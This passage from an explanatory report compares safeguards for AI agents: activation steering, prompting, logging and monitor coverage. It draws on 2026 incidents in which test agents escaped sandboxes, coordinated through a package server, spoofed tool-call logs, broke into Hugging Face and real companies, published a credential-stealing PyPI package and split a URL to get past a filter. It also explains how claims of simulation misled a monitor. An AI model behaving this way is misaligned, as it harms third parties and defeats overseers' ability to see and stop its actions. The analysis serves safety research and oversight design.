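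Control experiments partly support this reading. Pushing Llama's activations in a random direction reduced harmful steps from 73.8% to 40.0%, so disruption by itself has some effect. The chosen direction reduced them to 16.7%, which disruption alone doesn't explain. For Qwen, a version that changed only five activations kept harmful steps at 4.35% with no broken output. The same version worked badly on Llama, where it left harmful steps at 64.3%. Some of these percentages are based on few cases, with at most 14 harmful steps for Gemma.

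Steering begins only after an alarm, so ordinary work suffered less than one might expect from the broken output. Luo and colleagues reran harmless tasks that the unprotected agents had completed, with the whole system on, and the agents still completed 93.4% of them.

In another test, the researchers planted harmful instructions in material the agent read. The probe, which had been trained on openly malicious tasks, did not reliably raise an alarm, so the system could not be relied on to start the steering itself. When the researchers applied the steering by hand at the right moment, harmful steps fell from 86.7% to 6.7% with no broken output. Luo and colleagues do not consider AgentLens a standalone safety system and recommend combining it with sandboxes, permissions and review of risky commands.

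### Would an instruction have done as well?

A deployer can ask for most behaviours in the prompt, without access to the model's activations. In October 2026, two comparisons tested whether steering works better than prompting.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. With each method, they tried to make the model express a given concept in its answers and measured what else changed. The table shows results for five of the methods on the smaller model, with each quality scored from 0 to 2.

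| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss in answering the question | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Steering with learned strength at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Steering with a plain average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

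Any steering method that had a stronger effect than this prompt also had more side effects overall. The overall measure of side effects also covered mathematics, knowledge, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The plain average difference, the method in the toy example, did worse than the prompt in all three columns.

The fourth row is a method by Heyman and Vandeputte, who trained steering to imitate the effect of a prompt. In their own tests of personality traits, it beat prompting on all three models. The two results are compatible because the method does produce more of the target behaviour, but Yang and colleagues also measured the damage to other qualities. Weak steering sometimes improved those qualities, so it doesn't necessarily do damage at every strength.

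Those tests concerned writing. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, included the decision that the insurance company's agent got wrong: whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, the best steering method made the right first decision in 42.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% for a prompt. But when the missing information arrived and the agent had to complete the call, steering succeeded in only 16.3% of cases, and prompting in 24.5%. (The method with the best first decisions was not the one with the best completions, which reached 18.3%.)

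In longer conversations, where the tools kept track of earlier calls, steering did slightly better than prompting. The best steering method completed 63 of 600 conversations with Qwen, compared with 57 for prompting and 50 for the unmodified model. Both methods' success rates are too low for real use. Prompting did much better on simple rules for wording. The models followed these rules in 90% to 96% of cases with prompting, and in 28% to 39% with the best steering methods. When the rule was to end with one exact sentence, no steering method ever succeeded.

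This evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and better methods may narrow the gap. Steering can also help an agent do its job. *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers coding agents that keep reasoning over information they already have or call tools without taking in the results. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) applied the method to a model with 27 billion weights and also found it helped the agent resolve tasks.

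### The case for intervening

The argument for intervening inside the model is that an internal change could stop it from making the wrong tool call, whereas a log records a misdirected file only after it has been sent. The change would act within the model's computation, so it wouldn't have to wait for an employee to respond. A change to the weights would also go wherever the model went, including to deployers who keep no logs.

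The most attractive of these claims is that intervening inside the model prevents harm, and the agent experiments do show fewer harmful actions. But an external rule that blocks unknown addresses also prevents harm, and it does so without changing the model's other behaviour, as steering usually does. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and found that between a third and a half of the tested pairs affected each other. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

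The side effects of steering can depend on which of two behaviours is steered. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. If the insurance company steered its agent to say when it was unsure about an address, the agent might check the address less carefully. Comparing the two steering directions can't reveal this conflict, because any measure of their similarity is the same whichever one is steered. Ong and colleagues' forecast, which uses only the unsteered model, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. The forecast can help people decide what to test, but it isn't reliable enough to replace testing.

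Steering also prevents only the problems its direction covers. Steering against deception, like a deception detector, doesn't help with an honest mistake. Steering towards caution might help, but it would also affect the thousands of emails with correct addresses. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) gives this side effect as a reason for conditional steering, which acts only when the activations indicate a problem. Conditional steering therefore depends on a detector and fails when the detector misses a problem, as AgentLens did with planted instructions.

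Steering with a fixed push has the advantage of speed, since it adds only a few arithmetic operations per token. The advantage is smaller for AgentLens, a more careful version, which needs about eight trial commands and a second language model to evaluate each one before the agent can continue. It can easily be slower than a monitor that reads one proposed command and blocks it. Automatic permission checks also run without waiting for a person, so steering isn't the only safeguard that works at machine speed.

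Someone who downloads only a model's weights gets any changes made to those weights, but not a steering vector, which is part of the software that runs the model. They can also train the weights further, which may undo the changes. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often undo changes to its representations too.

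Safeguards can weaken without an attacker. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that ordinary adaptation, such as tuning a coding agent to a company's own software, can make unsafe behaviour possible again even as the agent gets better at its work. The paper distinguishes suppressing a behaviour at a narrow surface from reshaping the model so that safe behaviour persists through such changes. A company that tests its agent only for usefulness after fine-tuning would not notice if safe behaviour had been lost.

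A developer that keeps its weights private can control further training and retest after each round, so durability is mainly a problem for open-weight models. For them, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data is more robust than trying to remove the knowledge later. Filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It can't prevent an agent from emailing a file to the wrong address, because that mistake requires no dangerous knowledge.

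## Coverage: which agents and actions each approach can reach

A perfect monitor catches nothing from an agent it isn't attached to, and steering does nothing for an agent whose operator never switches it on. Coverage, or the share of agents, actions and harms that a safeguard can reach, is separate from recall, because researchers measure recall only on cases the monitor has read. Across all harmful actions, the two multiply:

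share of harmful actions caught = coverage × recall

Suppose the insurance company's monitor has a recall of 90% on the actions it reads, but it reads only 60% of the harmful actions because some sub-agents aren't connected to it. It would then catch 54% of all harmful actions. A perfect monitor connected to the same agents would catch 60%, while extending the existing monitor to every agent would catch 90%.

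A monitor can cover nearly all of agents' activity and still miss most of the harm. If it reads 99.9% of a million actions, it leaves 1,000 unread, and those could include every harmful one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI had reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. But that figure described only one category of activity. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

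### Who holds the logs and who can reach the internals

Logging needs only the agent's text and tool calls, while probes, steering and retraining need the model itself. Who has each kind of access depends on where the agent runs.

| Setting | Who holds the logs | Who can read or change the internals | Where coverage tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | The developer | The developer | Traffic for which nobody switched the safeguard on |
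| Third-party deployer using a hosted model | The deployer has the agent's log; the developer has the model's inputs and outputs; tool providers have their own calls | The developer | Deployers that keep no log; actions the developer cannot observe |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Whoever runs it, and the services the agent contacts | Whoever runs it; the developer only before release | Operators who don't want safeguards |
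| Developer's internal training and test runs | The developer, sometimes with an outside partner | The developer | Runs with safeguards deliberately off; runs nobody thought to include |

On its own hosted service, a developer can log, probe, steer and retrain without outside help, but it has to apply most safeguards to each stream of traffic separately. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where it collected human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges.

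If the insurance company builds its agent on a hosted model, the developer and the company each see only part of what happens. The developer receives the customer's message and the search results as the model's input, and the proposed email as its output. It could also run a probe on the activations, and the same probe could cover every other company that uses the model. But the developer has no access to the mail server's log, so it may never learn whether the email was sent. The insurance company has that log and the customer's record, but not the activations.

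Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can apply every safeguard in this comparison or none of them. Hugging Face had a good reason to run one when it investigated the July intrusion. Its staff first gave the attack logs to hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own infrastructure, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

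Coverage should be easiest in a developer's internal runs, where one company controls the model, the tools and the network. But developers switch off some safeguards there to find out what a model can do without them. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic ran their models without the classifiers that protect their products.

Safety training is harder to leave out by accident than monitoring, because it is part of the weights. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models tested had their safety training but no classifiers or misuse monitoring. They still attacked real systems, so the advantage is only in coverage. Developers also sometimes test versions of a model without safety training.

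### The signals before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. They used that server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat.

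The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated their behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

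The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except the date Hugging Face cut off access, which comes from METR.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents leave notes for one another on the package server. Around 26 May, an internal team observes this and some forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response are still unaware of the message board |
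| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the server unavailable, and an alert follows | Responders find that agents have gained administrator access. They take the server offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it. Tests resume on 7 July |
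| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI lists no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI lists no alert. Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity on the package server | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
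| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

Oversight can fail when nobody records an action, nobody notices the record, the people who notice don't get the activity stopped, or nobody knows whose agent was responsible. All four happened here, but they were not equally serious.

### What OpenAI recorded and what it noticed

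OpenAI had recorded most of what the agents did. METR picked 100 messages at random from the main board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because the agents' sandboxes had reset or transcripts ended early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them.

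In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the system that carries out tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The rule that infrastructure should write the log fails if an agent gains control of that infrastructure.

METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This claim is hard to reconcile with METR's examples, which came from transcripts OpenAI supplied.

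Noticing what the agents were doing was a bigger problem. The alerts on 27 June and 19 July came from security tools that detect things like network scans and unusual account activity without reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole intrusion. The reasoning would have been informative, because OpenAI describes the agents as highly explicit in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated graders.

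The warning signs were harder to see at the time than they may seem in hindsight. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by a European think tank, argues that the main difficulty was finding them, not concealment. Parts of the transcripts showed that agents recognised their actions as illegitimate, but someone would have had to pick those passages out of millions of runs while the system was operating.

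### Escalation and attribution

The most serious failures came after people had noticed problems. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June, responders learned that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network, but the run continued. The responders repaired the server in July, but tests resumed within two days, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. More logging would not have prevented this, because the responders already had enough information to stop the tests.

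OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It is now writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause a run. Its account suggests that responders handled the July outage mainly as a compromised server, and the people in charge did not learn why it mattered that agents were communicating across separate tests.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both failed to attribute the attack. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know they were connected to the attack Hugging Face had just described publicly.

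Comparing records revealed the connection. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Citing OpenAI's conference talk, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by making this request. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigation also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

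An agent identifier might have shortened the search, but only if it had reached Hugging Face. The agents used other people's credentials and sent some requests through outside services, which would probably have removed any identifier OpenAI attached.

### What OpenAI says would have caught the agents

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

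This claim is retrospective. OpenAI already knew what the agents had done, and it says hindsight improved its recall for this kind of behaviour. It doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises, so outsiders can't judge whether the decisive page would have stood out. METR did not test the claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of its investigation.

Paging staff earlier might also have changed nothing, since they let the run continue after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the new monitor. Teams that receive a page are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

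OpenAI makes similar claims about safeguards that its products already had:

- Its cybersecurity safeguards would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe.
- Its auto-review model, which checks tool calls that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.
- With the standing instructions and surrounding software of the Codex product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell in some tests to less than 1% of its original level.

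The last two results are preliminary. If they hold up, OpenAI already had effective safeguards for this behaviour and wasn't using them in these tests.

OpenAI held the weights of both models, so it could also have used probes or steering on these runs. Its plan instead relies on stronger isolation, monitoring and further training. Holding the weights also let OpenAI stop all training and use of the research model on 25 July, which logs alone would not have allowed. The developer of an open-weight model could not have stopped other people from training or using copies they had already downloaded.

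### Anthropic's search through its transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Within a day of starting, it had found the three intrusions into real systems that it reported on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, so about three months had passed before anyone noticed it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

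Anthropic had the transcripts throughout, and it writes that either it or Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments, could have found the problem sooner by reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier work on monitoring internal agents had failed to cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

The first search also had incomplete coverage, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A better detector would not have found it in the first search, because that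 search did not include those transcripts.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, including non-cybersecurity tests, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. A first filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

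This result is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of recall. A search with only a 50% chance of finding each incident independently would still find all four about 6% of the time. Because the first stage looked for signs of internet access, it could also have missed harm that left none.

The wide search did not rule out less serious incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, describes cases that the company considers significantly less severe, with minimal real-world effects. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Others involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models' actions during tests included visa applications and a false tip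 to police.

In another group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A safeguard can therefore apply to every agent in a company without covering everything those agents do.

### Gaps in the monitoring of internal agents

A company may not know which of its agents go unmonitored. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, or any calls to sub-agents. Changing one setting could also cause the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making a monitor much less likely to read it. METR said this flaw was far from obvious without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

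Such gaps arise partly because running the most capable monitor on everything is expensive. Developers often use cheaper monitors widely and keep stronger ones for activity they consider risky, so the rule that sorts the activity determines what the stronger monitors cover. If the insurance company sorted its agents by department, for example, a sub-agent that belonged to no department might get a cheaper monitor or none.

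Later stages can lose cases too. A filter may discard an alert before anyone reads it, or a reviewer may reach it too late. Suppose a company's monitors cover 90% of harmful actions and have a recall of 80%, and 70% of the true alerts reach someone in time. The company can then respond in time to

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 50%

of the harmful actions, although none of the three figures looks alarming by itself. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it sometimes changes filters without measuring the effect on recall.

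Coverage is easier to test than recall because the tester doesn't need examples of harm. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending agent activity through the live system and checking whether the monitors pick it up. The test should include sub-agents, evaluation runs and agents with access to sensitive data or model weights. Companies change their systems constantly and the results soon go out of date, so Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by outside evaluators working inside the company.

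A developer can also attach safeguards where the model runs instead of to each agent program. Every agent has to send its text to a model, so a control there would cover a new agent even if its creator forgot to add monitoring. Anthropic is building such controls for internal use, to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Logging works with any model, but someone has to do it

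Logging's biggest coverage advantage is that it works with any model, whereas a probe or steering direction needs at least retesting when the model changes. Logging also works for people who neither built nor run the agent. Hugging Face recorded the attack without knowing which model was behind it, and could not have put a probe on that model.

The weakness of logging is that it depends on many separate organisations. Each deployer has to keep a log, attach a monitor and respond to alerts. The services an agent contacts can keep their own records, but they also have to check those records. The organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed Claude in their systems.

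A developer can change a hosted model's weights on its own, and the change reaches even deployers that keep no logs. This makes internal intervention attractive for protecting against careless deployers, provided the developer has anticipated the problem. For instance, a developer could train its model to ask for clarification when two names match, but the developer cannot know which law firm the customer means.

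Hostile operators are harder to cover. Someone who runs an open-weight model to commit fraud has no reason to keep a log for others to inspect, and can try to train away the developer's safety changes. Both approaches then lose most of their reach where the model is run. The remaining coverage comes from the banks, email providers and hosting companies the agent has to deal with, each of which can observe only the actions that pass through its own systems.

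## Effectiveness: what happens when both are tried on the same behaviour

A safeguard that reaches an agent can still fail to work. For the insurance company's misdirected file, an effective safeguard could do any of four things:

- prevent the harm, so that the file never leaves the company
- detect the problem in time for someone to limit the damage
- explain afterwards why the agent chose that address
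- make the same error rarer next time.

A safeguard may be good at preventing errors, detecting them in time or explaining them, and bad at the others. A rule that refuses unknown addresses prevents the error but doesn't show why the agent made it, while a complete log may explain the error without preventing it. Testing prevention requires comparing the harm with and without the safeguard, and testing timely detection requires measuring recall, false alarms and delay. A good explanation should predict what the agent does when the circumstances change.

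The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of four incidents in 2026. Its staff applied text monitors, tools that read activations, and retraining to much the same behaviour.

### Four attacks on real systems

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave them access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. In each run, one Claude model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

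Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that most concerns Anthropic. The model read that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It registered the name and published a package designed to steal credentials. To open the PyPI account, it first looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one, and eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

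An internal research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica, attacked machines at neighbouring addresses and broke into one of them. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked the company's web application in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. The model had identified the company as real but treated it as covered by the exercise.

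An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it an address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times over the run. It also gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic found this incident later than the other three and has not studied it in as much depth, so its tests of safeguards cover only those three.

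### Running the safeguards over the transcripts

Anthropic ran several of its safeguards over the three transcripts to find out which would have caught the attacks.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 7% of actions | Denies 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads stored transcripts | Flags about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the chain of thought | Flags the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |
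| Cyber classifiers, which block misuse | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns |

The new live monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents also caught the attacks reliably, though Anthropic gives no rates for these monitors. Because Anthropic designed them to catch this kind of failure, the result is little evidence of how well they would catch failures nobody has thought of.

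How much harm auto mode prevents depends on what the model does after a denial. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again. The research model rarely continued its attack after a denial, but auto mode denied only 7% of its actions, so it could have done a lot of damage first.

Auto mode also asks the user what to do after three denials in a row. If denials fell at random, the chance that any three consecutive actions would all be denied is

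Mythos 5: 0.66³ ≈ 29%

internal research model: 0.07³ ≈ 0.03%

Real denials probably cluster, but the user would still have heard about Mythos 5 much sooner. Anthropic suggests the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and in auto mode the classifier is instructed not to block activity that is an intended part of an exercise.

These percentages don't measure recall, because the actions include legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 found the real company at action 1,816 of about 2,074. If the 55% covers the whole transcript, denying every later action would account for only about 12 of the 55 percentage points, so most of the denials would have been in the permitted part of the exercise.

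### How a chain of thought misled a monitor

The offline monitor combines Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, with a second-stage filter. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

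This is the best-controlled comparison in the re-test, because only the reasoning changed while the monitor and the actions stayed the same. It supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's reasoning from auto mode.

With the internal research model, the reasoning helped the monitor instead. The actions and results alone didn't clearly show that anyone had been harmed, and the monitor probably caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A company that always removed the reasoning would have caught the Mythos 5 incident and probably missed this one. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and raising an alert if either version flags something, would have caught both.

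Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either version, so the one that flags half of Mythos 5's actions might also flag half of ordinary security work.

Even a fairly slow monitor could have prevented the PyPI attack, though not one that waited for the run to end. Mythos 5 settled on its plan by about action 69 and didn't publish the package until about action 1,395 of 1,881. If the actions were evenly spaced, that left at least seven hours, even if this was the shortest run.

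### What the cyber classifiers read

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5's cyber classifier reads activations. The classifier follows the two-stage design of Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests, in which a probe runs first and a language model second. The figure of over 40% comes from probe scores on the models' actions, without the prompt.

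Anthropic also tested the classifiers of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 and reports probe scores for them, which suggests the same design. But the probes may not have read the activations of the model that carried out the attack. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so its probe could have read the attacking model's activations for that transcript. The probes for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would have had to read a different model's activations as that model processed the text. They would then be assessing the transcript, much as a text monitor does, rather than the agent's internal state.

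Even a high flag rate is weak evidence that these classifiers can recognise an attack that has left its practice environment, because they may flag the exercise itself. Anthropic lists penetration testing and red teaming, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, and a capture-the-flag exercise is this kind of activity. Anthropic also sets a wide safety margin, so the classifiers block many harmless requests too.

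The classifiers fired on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, and flagged many turns before each model reached the internet. According to the system card, Fable 5's safeguards also flagged 407 of 410 episodes of ExploitBench, a test of how well models can write software exploits.

How informative an alert is depends on how much more often the classifier flags escaped runs than contained ones:

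odds after an alert = odds before × P(flag if escaped) / P(flag if contained)

Suppose one exercise in 1,000 escapes to a real system. If the classifier flags every escaped run and 99.3% of the contained ones, as on ExploitBench, then about one flagged exercise in 993 has escaped, which is almost the same rate as among all exercises, so an alert gives staff almost no new information.

The classifiers would still have prevented all three attacks, because one flagged turn is enough to end a session. They would also have ended nearly every legitimate exercise, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests. They are better suited to their intended purpose of stopping customers from using the model for attacks.

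### What the activations added

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It based this assessment largely on what the models had written. By September, Anthropic thought its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task. It also searched the models' activations for doubts they had not put into words.

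One tool was a natural language autoencoder, a model that describes activations in words. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. When Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, words such as "perhaps" had raised template lens scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched controls. At 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the autoencoder's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text did. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, but the description called the page real.

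Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details, and the template lens's single-word scores are hard to interpret. The 19% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the same descriptions appear where the model wasn't calling anything simulated.

The payment page was real, so activations that represent it could resemble those for "a real payment page" even if the model had not drawn any conclusion. Similarly, according to the system card, a description can show that the model associates its situation with a concept, but not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

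The autoencoder's descriptions also suggested that Mythos 5 was making excuses. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about its situation. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless (4%), the descriptions repeatedly included something like "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may just have described the text.

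In the research model, the same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets and then carried on. The signal did not reliably appear in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This difference makes the signal less likely to be noise, but the more innocent explanation still fits.

### Experiments on the text explained more

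Anthropic learned more about the causes by changing what the models read. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only 1% of actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs, but the preceding conversation changed how it interpreted them.

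Anthropic then edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. With stronger signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the results stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

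Reminders worked mainly when they were recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a message about the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the message was three turns old. If other agents behave similarly, the insurance company should remind its agent immediately before each email to check the address, instead of relying on an instruction from hours earlier.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded to evidence about whether it had permission. It took action against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns. Adding a domain record that confirmed the business was years old only lowered this to about 67%, since the model had already identified the company as real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

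The internal research model's main problem was that it had no way to end an impossible task. When Anthropic gave it a command for doing so without penalty, it used the command in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Without the command, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the moment it recognised the real company, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

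These experiments required a complete transcript and the ability to rerun the same model, but no access to activations. However, editing a transcript may make the model behave unusually, and the rest of the conversation still contains its earlier misdeeds. Anthropic says it most trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. But the July assessment had relied on written reasoning, and the reruns helped reveal how misleading that reasoning was.

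### Do activations reveal what words hide?

FAR.AI's deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that monitoring text has structural limits and that methods using a model's internal representations are more promising. The argument matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative, a trend AISI reported in December.

Anthropic's system card describes several cases where the model's activations and words seem to differ. In one, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and then it split a web address into fragments to get past the filter. The autoencoder described this as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". But the fragments were in the command, where a text monitor could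 have read them.

In another case, the model described an image it had never received, and the autoencoder indicated that the model was making the description up. A program that checked whether the conversation contained an image would have been enough to catch this.

A third case supports the argument better. A user tried to get Mythos 5 to continue a manual for a cyberattack, and the model refused after a few lines. Its answer did not mention a test, but the autoencoder repeatedly described a suspicion of being tested. No external record could have contained that description. But Anthropic cannot tell whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

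These selected examples don't show how often words and activations mismatch, because an AI investigator looked for mismatches in transcripts that probes or other checks, such as Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, had already flagged. The probes ran on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training, and Anthropic fixed some of the training problems they revealed. But Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the PyPI attack.

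### Probes and text monitors on the same data

A fairer test is to run a probe and a text monitor on the same conversations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with deceptive and honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Its text monitor was GPT-4o, which judged from each transcript whether Llama had responded deceptively. The best probes performed about as well as GPT-4o, although the researchers had spent more effort improving the probes.

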